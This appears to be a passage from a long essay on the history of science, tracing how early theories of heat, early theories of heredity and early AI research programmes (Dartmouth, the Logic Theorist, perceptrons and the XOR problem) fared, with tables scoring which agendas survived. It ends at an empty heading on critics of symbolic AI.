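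Kelvin's papers are an unreliable guide to what his colleagues believed. In 1849 he wrote that almost everyone except Joule accepted the conservation of heat. Brush considers this wrong about physicists, most of whom had already adopted the wave theory of heat. In 1851 Kelvin wrote that Davy had established half a century earlier that heat is motion. Brush suggests that physicists of the time read only the 1851 paper and concluded that the caloric theory had been refuted around 1800, while historians relied on the 1849 paper and concluded that it had lasted until about 1850. Both accounts leave out the wave theory.

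### Two kinetic theories the Royal Society turned down

In the kinetic theory, a gas is a crowd of molecules that fly about freely and collide. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli had worked out the main result in 1738. If a gas has N molecules of mass m and speed v in a volume V, their impacts on the walls produce a pressure P such that

PV = Nmv²/3

In Bernoulli's theory, halving a gas's volume doubles the number of molecular impacts on its container, and so doubles the pressure. Doubling the molecules' speed makes the impacts both twice as frequent and twice as hard, which quadruples the pressure. Few of Bernoulli's contemporaries adopted the theory, because it excluded both caloric and an ether filling the space between molecules.

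John Herapath, a self-taught Englishman, arrived at the same relation, apparently without knowing of Bernoulli. He sent his theory to the Royal Society in 1820. Davy, who became the Society's president that year, had long argued that heat is motion, but he disliked the theory's implication that there is a lowest possible temperature and apparently found the mathematics hard to follow. Herapath took the advice to withdraw his paper and published it in 1821 in the *Annals of Philosophy*, a respectable journal, where almost nobody paid attention to it. He had mistakenly taken temperature to be proportional to a molecule's momentum, *mv*, rather than to its kinetic energy.

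In 1845 John James Waterston, a Scottish engineer who taught naval cadets in Bombay, sent the Royal Society a long paper showing, among other things, that light and heavy molecules in a mixture of gases have the same average energy. *Every cloud* (Bushell, 2023) describes how the Society handled it. One referee, John Lubbock, called the paper "nothing but nonsense". The other, Baden Powell, praised Waterston's mathematical skill but found his starting hypothesis unsatisfactory. The Society printed a very short abstract and kept the manuscript, as its rules allowed. Waterston had not made a copy, and the Society offered him one only at his own expense.

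Waterston's paper stayed in the archive until 1891, when the physicist Lord Rayleigh followed up a reference to it. He had it printed the next year, nine years after Waterston's death. MacTutor's *Errors of the Royal Society* quotes Rayleigh's opinion that the failure to publish had probably held the subject back by "ten or fifteen years". Herapath's experience makes this less certain. His theory had been in print since 1821, and Joule is the only scientist known to have read his 1847 treatise soon after it appeared. Publication might have done as little for Waterston while physicists still pictured molecules as hanging in an ether.

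Clausius revived the theory in 1857, a year after another German, August Krönig, published a short paper on it. Clausius had been thinking about molecular motion since before 1850 and does not seem to have needed the earlier English or Scottish work. Waterston could still have influenced him indirectly, because Krönig may have seen a summary of Waterston's ideas. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Waterston, John James* (2008) suggests that Krönig came across one by Helmholtz.

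The revived theory met a good objection almost at once. Clausius calculated that oxygen molecules at the freezing point of water travel at about 461 metres per second, and the Dutch meteorologist C. H. D. Buys-Ballot asked why a smell then takes a minute or so to cross a room. Clausius replied that molecules collide so often that they make slow progress in any one direction. James Clerk Maxwell then used the average distance between collisions to predict that the viscosity of a gas does not depend on its density. The measurements available in 1859 appeared to contradict this, and Maxwell expected the theory to fail as a result, but his own experiments in the 1860s showed that the prediction was correct. The theory still gave the wrong value of γ for common gases, and physicists could not explain why until the arrival of quantum theory.

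### How much of caloric theory survived

The caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid, is on Laudan's list of successful theories that scientists later rejected, and philosophers still argue about whether it belongs there. Stathis Psillos argued in 1994 that it does not. According to his abstract on PhilArchive, the laws of heat measurement, the laws of gases compressed without losing heat, and Carnot's theory were approximately true, can be derived within thermodynamics, and did not depend on heat being a material substance. On this view, scientists could drop the fluid without losing the theory's successes.

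Hasok Chang disagrees on both the history and the logic. In *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents* (2002), he argues that beliefs about the fluid's properties were central to the theory's successes, and that even when later scientists keep part of a theory, this does not show that the part is true.

Laplace's work on the speed of sound gives some support to both Psillos and Chang. It supports Psillos because the formula needs only the fact that compressed air gets warmer, and Waterston showed in 1858 that his own kinetic theory was an equally good basis for the calculation. But Laplace had reason to expect the warming because he thought that pressure squeezes caloric out of a hidden state, which supports Chang.

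Carnot's proof is harder for Psillos because its decisive step depends on the conservation of heat, and Clausius had to replace that step. Psillos could answer that a person could accept conservation without accepting that heat is a material fluid, but in practice the two assumptions went together. Helmholtz wrote in 1845 that a material theory of heat requires conservation above all, and he gave up the material theory because friction creates heat. It seems that the results can stand without the fluid, but that the people who found them used it to get there.

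The argument continues in more recent work. Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, thinks historians' ordinary standards can settle it by testing how well each side interprets what Black and Lavoisier wrote about whether heat is material. Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, warns that giving up a word can hide the survival of the theory behind it. With heat, a word also survived while the theory behind it changed. In 1837 the Edinburgh mathematician Philip Kelland was still writing about particles of "caloric", but he had them transmit heat by vibrating, as the ether did in the wave theory.

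Caloric theory counts as a partial survival whether Psillos or Chang is right, because physicists dropped its central claim but kept several of its results.

### Scoring the agendas

The agendas below come from modern histories because heat has no obvious counterpart to Priestley's chapter on electricity. According to Brush, Traill and Bailly compared only three views of what heat is: a fluid, a vibration of the ether and a motion of matter. They left out Fourier and Carnot, whose theories did not explain what heat is. Georg Muncke's long critical review of 1841, in a German dictionary of physics, might contain a fuller list.

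Relying on historians has probably inflated the survival rate. Five of the seven agendas survived as core and two survived in part, whereas four of Priestley's seven disappeared. This sample certainly omits some failures. For decades writers described heat as a repulsive force, and a few experimenters tried to detect hot objects pushing each other apart. The Paris academy also received several papers on the nature of heat between 1838 and 1847 but printed only their titles or brief summaries.

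The total also depends on how the surviving agendas are grouped. Rumford, Herapath and Joule all held that heat is motion. If their agendas are counted as one, the core survived in three agendas out of five. Counting the three views that Traill and Bailly compared gives one in three, and both men dismissed the one that survived. Carnot's score is debatable too. He gets full credit because his theorem and method are still in the textbooks, but he would get only partial credit if the conservation of caloric were taken as his central claim.

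| Agenda | Date | Verdict at the time | Outcome | Descent or rediscovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caloric (Lavoisier, Laplace) | 1780s to 1830s | Leading theory until about 1830 | Survived in part | Descent, partly through Carnot |
| Heat as a motion of matter (Rumford, Davy) | From 1798 | Well known, but few accepted it | Survived as core | Descent, through Joule |
| Conduction (Fourier) | 1807 to 1822 | Won a prize, with doubts about rigour | Survived as core | Descent |
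| Engine theory (Carnot) | 1824 | Little noticed for a decade | Survived as core | Descent, through Clapeyron, Kelvin and Clausius |
| Wave theory (Ampère) | 1830s and 1840s | Most popular theory among physicists | Survived in part, as the account of radiant heat | Descent |
| Kinetic theory of gases (Herapath, Waterston) | 1820 to 1850s | Turned down by the Royal Society and ignored | Survived as core; revived | Mostly rediscovery |
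| Conversion of work and heat (Mayer, Joule) | 1840s | Refused in Paris; Kelvin hesitated | Survived as core | Descent, mainly from Joule |

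## What became of the early theories of heredity?

For most of the nineteenth century, heredity was not a subject of its own. According to Olby (1990), in *The Emergence of Genetics*, biologists treated heredity, fertilisation and growth as aspects of generation, the process by which living things reproduce. Between 1865 and 1918 they proposed many theories of what parents pass on to their offspring. By the 1920s most agreed that parents pass on genes, distinct units that lie on the chromosomes and come in pairs, which separate when an organism makes sperm or eggs.

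Unlike the study of heat, this field has a good contemporary list of its rival theories. The French zoologist Yves Delage published a survey of almost 900 pages in 1895, and Edmund B. Wilson's textbook *The cell in development and inheritance* (1900) recommended it as exhaustive. Maurizio (1898), in *Yves Delage, La structure du Protoplasma et les théories sur l'Hérédité*, describes how Delage sorted the theories. One class, the organicists, thought that a body gets its form from its cells and tissues acting on each other as it grows. The others attributed heredity to tiny particles of living matter, but disagreed about what the particles do:

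- Herbert Spencer, Ernst Haeckel and others thought that an organism's particles are all alike, and that each influences the whole body through its polarity, shape or vibration.
- Armand Gautier, Gottfried Berthold and others thought that the particles differ, but that organs depend on how they are grouped, so no particle stands for any one organ.
- Charles Darwin, Carl Nägeli, August Weismann and others thought that each particle stands for a particular character or part of the body.

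Delage had a low opinion of all these theories. He thought the chemical theorists had started from a sound basis but developed nothing from it. He also thought that theories in which particles represent characters were bound to be wrong, because nobody can guess the fine structure of living matter by thought alone. Maurizio names more than twenty nineteenth-century theorists, but not Gregor Mendel.

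### Darwin's gemmules and Galton's rabbits

Darwin published his theory of heredity, pangenesis, in 1868. It held that every part of the body throws off minute buds called gemmules, which collect in the reproductive organs. A fertilised egg would contain gemmules from both parents, and each would grow into the kind of part it came from. Some could lie dormant for generations, which would explain why a grandparent's features can reappear. A part that had changed during the parent's life would throw off changed gemmules, so the offspring could inherit the change.

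*The Darwin of pangenesis* (Hodge, 2010) argues that Darwin had worked out most of his theory of pangenesis by the early 1840s, when physiologists could still believe that cells form from smaller matter. By 1868 they thought that every cell comes from another cell dividing, and no prominent physiologist endorsed the theory. Some naturalists liked it much better. *Alfred Russel Wallace's Darwinian Opposition to Eugenics* quotes Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, calling the hypothesis "sublime in its simplicity".

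Francis Galton tested his cousin Darwin's theory of pangenesis on rabbits. He chose silver-greys, which normally have only silver-grey young, and gave them blood from rabbits of other colours. If gemmules, the theory's particles of heredity, travelled in the blood, the young should have been mongrels. He first replaced about an eighth of each rabbit's blood, and the young were all silver-grey except one with a white foot. To transfuse more, he removed the fibrin that makes blood clot, but then several females failed to breed, and he wondered whether the gemmules had been in the fibrin. So he joined the neck arteries of pairs of rabbits to let whole blood flow between them. He bred 88 young in 13 litters from these rabbits and found no sign of a change of breed. His letters appear in Darwin's *Correspondence with Francis Galton* (1924).

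In March 1871 Galton told the Royal Society that pangenesis, as he interpreted it, was incorrect. Darwin replied in *Nature* that he had never mentioned blood, and that plants and single-celled animals reproduce without having any. His objection was fair but late, since Galton had been writing to him about the rabbit transfusions for over a year and Darwin had sent advice and encouragement. Darwin's book also said that the gemmules "circulate freely", which he changed in later editions. The transfusions disproved one version of pangenesis, but every version also conflicted with the cell theory.

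A 2018 article, *The criticisms of pangenesis*, argues for reviving Darwin's theory because biologists have since found DNA and RNA circulating in the blood. That discovery would not validate his central claim that an offspring grows out of material sent from every part of its parents' bodies.

### Nägeli, Weismann and de Vries

Nägeli, a Swiss botanist, noticed that offspring inherit about equally from both parents even though an egg is far larger than a sperm. He concluded that only a small part of the egg carries heredity. In 1884 he named the hereditary substance idioplasm and pictured it as a network of strands running through the whole body. He thought the strands were made of crystal-like groups of molecules called micelles, whose arrangement determined the organism's characters. Delage mocked him for counting the layers of water around the micelles and deciding that their bundles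 were flattened.

Weismann, a German zoologist, also believed in a special hereditary substance, which he called the germ plasm and thought was in the cell nucleus. In his theory, some of it passes unchanged from the fertilised egg to the reproductive cells of the next generation. The rest builds the body, and nothing passes from the body back to the germ plasm. Offspring therefore cannot inherit changes that their parents acquired during life. To test this, Weismann cut off the tails of mice for five generations, and all 901 of their young had normal tails. This was limited evidence against his opponents, who mostly believed in the inheritance of habits and the effects of use, not of injuries.

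Weismann wrongly thought that an embryo's cells share out the hereditary particles as they divide, until each kind of cell has only the ones it needs. In 1891 the embryologist Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo, and each could grow into a complete larva. Delage complained that Weismann invented a new sort of particle for every difficulty, with spare ones for regrowing lost parts and reserve ones for budding. He also said that biologists had rarely changed their minds so quickly about such an important question without decisive new facts.

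The Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries kept Darwin's idea of hereditary particles but dropped the idea that they travel through the body. In his intracellular pangenesis of 1889, the nucleus contains separate "pangenes" for different characters, and a pangene becomes active by moving into the rest of the same cell. This was compatible with cell theory. *Pangenèse* credits Darwin's hypothesis with two ideas that early geneticists kept, that heredity depends on particles and that passing on a character is separate from developing it. In 1909 the Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen shortened de Vries's word to "gene".

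De Vries cared more about his mutation theory, which he published from 1901 to 1903. In 1886 he had found unusual evening primroses growing beside ordinary ones in a field near Hilversum, and he concluded that new species arise in sudden jumps. However, *From natural theology to the extended synthesis* points out that these plants have irregular chromosomes. Such irregularities turned out to have caused many of his new forms. Biologists kept the idea of sudden heritable changes but dropped the claim that species generally begin with one.

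### Mendel's peas

Mendel, a friar in Brno who taught physics and natural history, crossed varieties of pea that differed in a single character. When he crossed round-seeded plants with wrinkled-seeded ones, the hybrid seeds were all round. The plants grown from those seeds self-fertilised and produced 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. The same experiment with yellow and green seeds gave 6,022 yellow and 2,001 green, or 3.01 to 1.

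In modern notation, the hybrid carries a factor A for round seeds and a factor a for wrinkled ones. Half of its pollen and half of its egg cells carry A, and the other halves carry a. Random fertilisation then gives

¼ AA + ½ Aa + ¼ aa

Seeds with Aa look round because A is dominant, so there are three round seeds for each wrinkled one. The theory also predicts that a third of the round seeds should be AA and breed true, and the other two-thirds should be Aa, though the two kinds look the same. Mendel grew 565 plants from round seeds and found that 193 bred true and 372 did not, a ratio of 1 to 1.93.

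### Why did so few people take up Mendel's work?

Mendel presented his results in 1865 and published them the next year. *The Reification of Mendel* (Brannigan, 1979) found that local newspapers reported the lectures favourably and that the journal went to 138 addresses abroad. A few botanists cited the paper over the next three decades. Wilhelm Focke mentioned it 15 times in an 1881 book on plant hybrids, noting that Mendel "believed that he found constant numerical proportions". A Russian student, Ivan Schmalhausen, apparently understood the ratios in 1874, but nobody built on them. Mendel wrote in a letter, quoted in *Johann Gregor Mendel*, that his lecture had met with divided opinion and that, as far as he knew, no one had repeated the experiments.

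Brannigan disagrees with the many writers who have said that Mendel was ahead of his time because botanists were not used to mathematics or to following single characters. Breeders had followed single characters since the 1790s, and long before Mendel several had seen one pea colour dominate another and the hidden colour return. In his view, botanists read Mendel's paper as one more study of whether crossing can create new species, and took from it the familiar result that hybrids revert to their parents. Gliboff, in *Origins of Genetics*, also thinks the paper was neither hard to find nor hard to understand, and that twentieth-century readers misunderstood it because they ignored the botany of its time.

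Müller-Wille (2018) suggests in *Gregor Mendel and the History of Heredity* that Mendel was neither ahead of his time nor behind it. Mendel combined ideas from physics, plant hybridisation, cell theory and sheep breeding. These fields had developed largely independently, and few readers would have known all of them.

Bad luck also contributed to the neglect of Mendel's paper. Nägeli corresponded with Mendel for seven years and encouraged him to cross hawkweeds, which did not follow the ratios Mendel had found in peas. Botanists later learned that hawkweeds often set seed without fertilisation, but at the time Mendel seemed to have found a counterexample to his own rule. Obscurity is probably the weakest explanation, because anyone using Focke's book could have found the paper. Brannigan's account fits the citations better, since Focke saw the ratios and did not think they mattered.

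In 1900 de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak each reported similar results from their own crosses. De Vries's first published note did not mention Mendel. Correns received it on 21 April and by the next evening had finished a reply naming the discovery after Mendel. Correns had just lost priority to de Vries, and Brannigan suggests that crediting Mendel also denied it to de Vries. It is uncertain how much de Vries had learned from Mendel before 1900. He did not think highly of the result, and in 1901 he wrote to the English biologist William Bateson that "Mendelism is an exception to the general rule of crossing".

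### Biometricians and Mendelians

Bateson took up Mendel's work as part of an older quarrel. Galton had measured the heights of parents and children and found that, on average, children differ from the population mean by about two-thirds as much as their parents do. Karl Pearson, a mathematician, and W. F. R. Weldon, a zoologist, developed this approach into biometry, the statistical study of living things. Their main tool was correlation, a measure of resemblance that is 0 for unrelated quantities and 1 for a perfect match. In their "law of ancestral heredity", an individual's characters depend on all its ancestors, with each earlier generation counting for less. Like Darwin, they believed that evolution works on small, continuous differences.

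Bateson believed that evolution works by jumps, and in 1894 he published a book of 886 cases of discontinuous variation. Weldon reviewed it unfavourably, and the two argued in *Nature* about whether florists' flowers had changed gradually. *Weldon, Bateson, and the origins of genetics* describes how their playful disagreement turned into bitter antagonism as each man grew more committed to his own methods. When Bateson read Mendel in 1900, he saw characters that did not blend and used them as evidence against Weldon and the other biometricians.

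Weldon examined peas and showed in 1902 that commercial varieties cover a range of colours between yellow and green and a range of shapes between round and wrinkled. He also argued that a character's behaviour in a cross can depend on the plant's ancestry, and calculated that Mendel's counts were closer to the predicted ratios than one would usually expect by chance. The statistician R. A. Fisher made a stronger version of the argument about Mendel's counts in 1936, and Müller-Wille notes that scholars still disagree about it. Weldon was right about how variable peas are, but intermediate colours do not refute segregation, the separation of paired factors, because other factors and growing conditions can also affect colour.

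A way to reconcile the two sides was available almost immediately. Mendel himself had suggested that two or more factors determine flower colour in beans, whose hybrids had offspring ranging from crimson to pale violet. George Udny Yule, who had worked with Pearson, explained in 1902 how several factors could produce continuous variation. Neither side paid much attention. Discover partly blames Bateson's poor mathematics, which kept him from following the biometricians' arguments.

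### Morgan's white-eyed fly

Thomas Hunt Morgan, an American embryologist, was also sceptical. In 1909 he complained that Mendelians were turning facts into factors, and adding a second or third factor whenever one did not explain the facts. He doubted that chromosomes carried the factors.

The next year he found a white-eyed male among the red-eyed fruit flies in his laboratory. He mated it with red-eyed females, and nearly all of the 1,240 offspring had red eyes. Crossing these with each other produced the next generation:

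| | Red eyes | White eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Females | 2,459 | 0 |
| Males | 1,011 | 782 |

White eyes had disappeared and returned, as a recessive character should, but only in males. This happened because the eye-colour factor is on the X chromosome. A female has two X chromosomes and a male has one, which he gets from his mother. In this cross every daughter received an X with the red factor from her red-eyed father. The mothers had one X with the red factor and one with the white, so about half of the sons should have had white eyes. The actual share was 44%, probably because white-eyed flies survived less well.

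To test whether females could have white eyes, Morgan also mated the original white-eyed male with some of his red-eyed daughters. Of the 217 female offspring, 88 had white eyes. Within about a year he had accepted that genes lie on chromosomes, and his students were soon mapping the genes' positions.

### How Fisher joined the two camps

Human heights do not fall into clear classes as Morgan's flies did. In his 1918 paper *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance*, Fisher showed that Mendel's factors can also account for traits like height.

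Suppose height depends on ten factors, each with a tall and a short form that are equally common. Everyone has two copies of each factor, and every tall copy adds the same small amount. A person can have from 0 to 20 tall copies. About 18% of people have exactly ten, 88% have between 7 and 13, and one in a million has all twenty. A graph of these heights looks like the biometricians' bell curve. Differences in diet and health fill the gaps between the 21 possible heights, and with more factors the gaps become too small to notice.

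The same assumptions predict how closely parents and children resemble each other. A parent passes on one copy of each factor, chosen at random. If one parent has four more tall copies than average and the other parent is average, their child will therefore have, on average, two extra tall copies, half the first parent's deviation. Because the two generations vary equally, the correlation between parent and child is also one half, however many factors there are.

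If diet and health matter too, only part of a parent's extra height comes from tall copies. The correlation becomes

r(parent, child) = ½ × A/V

where V is the variance of height, meaning the average squared deviation from the mean, and A is the part of it due to the added effects of the factors. (Charlesworth and Edwards (2018), in *A century of variance*, credit Fisher's paper with introducing the term "variance".) When both parents are unusually tall by the same amount, their contributions add up, and the child's expected deviation is A/V of theirs. Galton's two-thirds is what one would find if A were two-thirds of V.

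Pearson had tried something similar in 1904 and concluded that Mendelism failed. He had assumed that one form of each factor is completely dominant. With a single factor, short parents can only pass on a short copy, so half of their children are tall, depending on the other parent. A third of tall parents have two tall copies and only tall children. The other two-thirds have one tall copy, and three-quarters of their children are tall, so 5/6 of all tall parents' children are tall. The correlation between parent and child is the difference between these shares, 5/6 − 1/2, or 1/3. Pearson had measured a correlation of about one half for human height.

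Fisher did not assume complete dominance. He estimated it from brothers and sisters, who have one chance in four of inheriting the same two copies of a factor and so sharing the effect of dominance. A parent and child normally share only one. This gives

r(siblings) = (½A + ¼D)/V

where D is the part of the variance due to dominance. Siblings should therefore be more alike than parents and children, and in Pearson's data on height the correlations were about 0.54 and 0.51. Fisher also allowed for tall people tending to marry each other, which raises both figures. The estimate of dominance is not secure, since siblings also share a home. But the measurements that Pearson had used against Mendelism no longer contradicted it.

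Pearson and a leading Mendelian, Reginald Punnett, refereed Fisher's paper for the Royal Society in 1916. Neither was enthusiastic, and Fisher withdrew it. The Royal Society of Edinburgh published it in 1918. Hill (2018), in *Contributions to quantitative genetic models by Yule and by Weinberg*, adds that Yule and the German doctor Wilhelm Weinberg had made earlier advances that would have contributed more if other researchers had known of them.

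### Did the better side win?

Weldon died in 1906, leaving a book on inheritance unfinished, and the historian Gregory Radick thinks biology lost something as a result. In *Disputed Inheritance* (2023), he argues that Mendel's ideas became the standard introduction to genetics because of how Weldon's debate with Bateson ended, and that few characters in nature behave like those of Mendel's peas. Radick believes that if Weldon had won, genetics would have emphasised how environments inside and outside the body limit the power of genes. Endersby, in *Gregory Radick, Disputed Inheritance*, summarises the thesis as Bateson having "out-talked" Weldon, and praises the detail and clarity of the evidence.

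In the online discussion *How a scholarly spat shaped a century of genetic research*, one critic replies that Weldon did not know that many separate genes can produce continuous variation, and relied on the ancestral law instead. On this view, Bateson was right about inheritance, but each side was wrong to dismiss the kind of variation the other studied. Fisher's result supports the critic, because it relies on segregation and does not need the ancestral law. Radick's argument is stronger as a criticism of how teachers introduce genetics. Geneticists accept that a gene's effect can depend on other genes and on the environment, but a student who starts with round and wrinkled peas may not learn this until much later.

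### Scoring the theories

By the standard of 1930s genetics textbooks, four of the seven agendas in the table below survived as core and three in part. As with heat, the list comes mostly from historians, and Delage's survey gives a much lower survival rate. Of the more than twenty theorists in Maurizio's review, probably only Weismann and de Vries, or about one in ten, proposed an account of heredity whose core survived.

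However, Delage's list omits Mendel, so even a contemporary list can miss a theory that later succeeded if experts had filed it under another subject. The list also contains a possible case of rediscovery. In DNA, characters depend on the order of the chemical units, and no single unit stands for a character. Gautier and Berthold had guessed something similar, but molecular biologists do not appear to have got the idea from them.

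The core-survival scores for de Vries and the biometricians are generous. De Vries thought pangenes left the nucleus to act, which genes do not do. The biometricians still earn credit for their statistical methods, which remain in use, but only partial credit if their central claim was the ancestral law. Scoring both more strictly leaves two core survivors out of seven. Counting the chromosome theory as a separate agenda would add one.

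| Agenda | Date | Verdict at the time | Outcome | Descent or rediscovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangenesis (Darwin) | 1868 | Physiologists thought it out of date; some naturalists admired it | Survived in part | Descent, through de Vries and Johannsen |
| Idioplasm (Nägeli) | 1884 | Influential, but Delage mocked its invented detail | Survived in part, as the idea of a hereditary substance | Descent, through Weismann |
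| Germ plasm (Weismann) | 1883 to 1890s | Won many converts quickly; Delage thought the facts did not justify it | Survived as core | Descent |
| Intracellular pangenesis (de Vries) | 1889 | Delage grouped it with theories he called sterile | Survived as core | Descent, through Johannsen |
| Mutation theory (de Vries) | 1901 to 1903 | Popular with those who doubted gradual evolution | Survived in part | Descent |
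| Biometry (Galton, Pearson, Weldon) | 1870s to 1910s | Mendelians rejected it | Survived as core | Descent, through Fisher |
| Mendel's factors | 1865 | Botanists cited it but did not build on it; Weldon attacked it after 1900 | Survived as core; revived | Mostly rediscovery, then descent after 1900 |

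## What became of the early research programmes in artificial intelligence?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) wrote down their topics before they had any results, which nobody did for heat or heredity. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a two-month meeting of ten people at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Their application, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), gave the field its name and listed seven topics:

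1. Automatic computers: the main obstacle is writing good programs, not the speed or memory of the machines.
2. Language: much of human thought may consist of manipulating words according to rules.
3. Neuron nets: a set of simplified nerve cells might form concepts if someone can find the right arrangement.
4. Size of a calculation: researchers need a measure of complexity to judge whether a method is efficient.
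5. Self-improvement: a truly intelligent machine will probably improve itself.
6. Abstractions: someone should classify them and describe how a machine could form them from sensory data.
7. Randomness and creativity: creative thinking may be competent thinking plus some guided randomness.

The most capable AI systems of late 2026 are large neural networks, which consist of simple connected units and learn from huge amounts of data. Programmers write the training procedure but not rules for each task. For about thirty of the seventy years since the proposal, most leading AI researchers thought this approach had little future.

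### Reasoning with symbols

According to KubeDojo's *The Summer AI Named Itself*, the only substantial program demonstrated at Dartmouth was the Logic Theorist. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written it with Cliff Shaw, a programmer at the RAND Corporation. It proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic, mostly by working backwards. To prove B, it looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and tried to prove A.

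*Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) reported that the Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, about half of them in less than a minute each. The program depended heavily on earlier results. It proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds with all the previous theorems in memory, took fifteen minutes with just one of them, and failed with none. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, it also found a better proof of Theorem 2.85 than the one in the book.

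The three men credited the Logic Theorist's success to heuristics, rules of thumb that direct a search towards promising steps. They estimated that an exhaustive search, their main alternative, would take hundreds or thousands of years to find some of the proofs. But the logician Hao Wang then showed that these proofs did not require heuristics. His program, which used none, proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes, as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pointed out in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965).

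Newell, Shaw and Simon's next program, the General Problem Solver, used means-ends analysis. It compared what it had with what it wanted, found a difference, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. A trace in *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* shows it turning "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R":

1. R is on the wrong side, so the program swaps the two parts.
2. The left part has "implies" where the goal has "or". The program rejects one rule because using it would be no easier than the original problem. A second rule turns "not-P implies Q" into "P or Q".
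3. P and Q are in the wrong order, so the program swaps them and reaches its goal.

Newell and Simon later stated the theory behind this work in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). A physical symbol system is a machine that stores symbols, combines them into expressions, and changes those expressions. They hypothesised that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action", and added that this was an empirical claim that could be false.

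### Programs that learn

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that improved with practice. It looked several moves ahead and scored each position it reached using a weighted sum of features, such as an advantage in pieces. When its score for the current position differed from the score it got by looking ahead, it adjusted the weights to bring the two closer, because the look-ahead score was usually more reliable. Samuel had it play against a copy of itself, and it eventually beat a former Connecticut champion.

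Ray Solomonoff, whose handwritten notes are among the best records of the Dartmouth meeting, wanted a general theory of learning from data. In the 1960s he proposed considering every computer program that could have produced the data so far. Each program gets a weight of

2^(−L)

where L is its length in bits, and the weighted programs then vote on what comes next. Suppose the data are 0101010101, and only two programs fit. One is 10 bits long and repeats "01" forever, while the other is 20 bits long and switches to printing only 1s. The shorter program has 1,024 times the weight, so the next digit is almost certainly 0.

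If a computable process generates the data, Solomonoff's predictions approach the best possible ones. But nobody can carry out the full calculation, because there is no general way to tell which programs will ever produce an output. Researchers still use his theory as an ideal when thinking about learning. Developers also train language models to predict what comes next in a text, though they didn't get the method from him.

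### The perceptron and the XOR problem

Neural networks are older than the Dartmouth proposal. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified nerve cell that adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the sum passes a threshold. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, added a way for such cells to learn. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) describes his Mark I perceptron, which had 400 photoelectric cells for recognising images. Electric motors changed the weights by turning adjustable resistors.

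For two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the output y is 1 if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0

and 0 otherwise. After each example, the learning rule compares y with the correct answer t and makes the changes

wᵢ ← wᵢ + (t − y)xᵢ and b ← b + (t − y)

so a correct answer changes nothing. For example, a perceptron can learn the OR function, which is 1 when at least one input is 1, starting with both weights and b at zero. The inputs (1, 1) give 0 when the answer should be 1, so both weights and b rise to 1. The inputs (0, 0) then wrongly give 1, so b falls back to 0. The perceptron now gets all four cases right. In general, if any set of weights can classify all the examples correctly, the rule will find one after a finite number of corrections.

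For some functions no such weights exist. The exclusive OR, or XOR, is 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. A single perceptron that computed it would have to satisfy four conditions:

- For (0, 0), b ≤ 0.
- For (1, 0), w₁ + b > 0.
- For (0, 1), w₂ + b > 0.
- For (1, 1), w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is zero or negative, w₁ + w₂ + b is also positive, which contradicts the fourth condition. Geometrically, no straight line can separate (1, 0) and (0, 1) from the other two points.

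A second layer solves the problem. One hidden unit computes OR by firing when x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, and another computes AND by firing when x₁ + x₂ > 1.5. The output unit fires when the first minus the second is above 0.5.

| Inputs | OR unit | AND unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

These weights are easy to choose by hand, but Rosenblatt's rule cannot learn them. It needs a correct answer for every unit it adjusts, and the examples give correct answers only for the output.

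### How researchers read *Perceptrons*

Marvin Minsky built a neural network in 1951. By the 1960s he was a leader of the symbolic school, and in 1969 he and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what single-layer networks can't do. They showed that these networks can't compute XOR, and that perceptrons whose units each see only part of an image cannot in general tell whether it contains an odd number of dots or whether a figure is all in one piece. They also judged, without proving it, that extending perceptrons to more layers would be sterile.

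Many people nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that this reading prevailed because symbolic AI was becoming an established discipline with its own authorities and funding. Funding figures reported by Cardon and colleagues support his argument. From 1964 to 1974, a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI money from two of the main American military funders. Rosenblatt died in 1971, and most of the remaining work on neural networks continued outside AI.

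Olazaran's approach may understate the technical reasons. In an earlier thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), he treats one side's technical superiority as a result of how a controversy ends, and so rules it out as a cause. But in 1969 nobody had a practical, widely known method for training several layers, and computers were far too slow for large networks. A funder who ignored the politics could reasonably have preferred symbolic AI, though giving up on neural networks almost entirely is harder to defend.

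### What the critics said about symbolic AI

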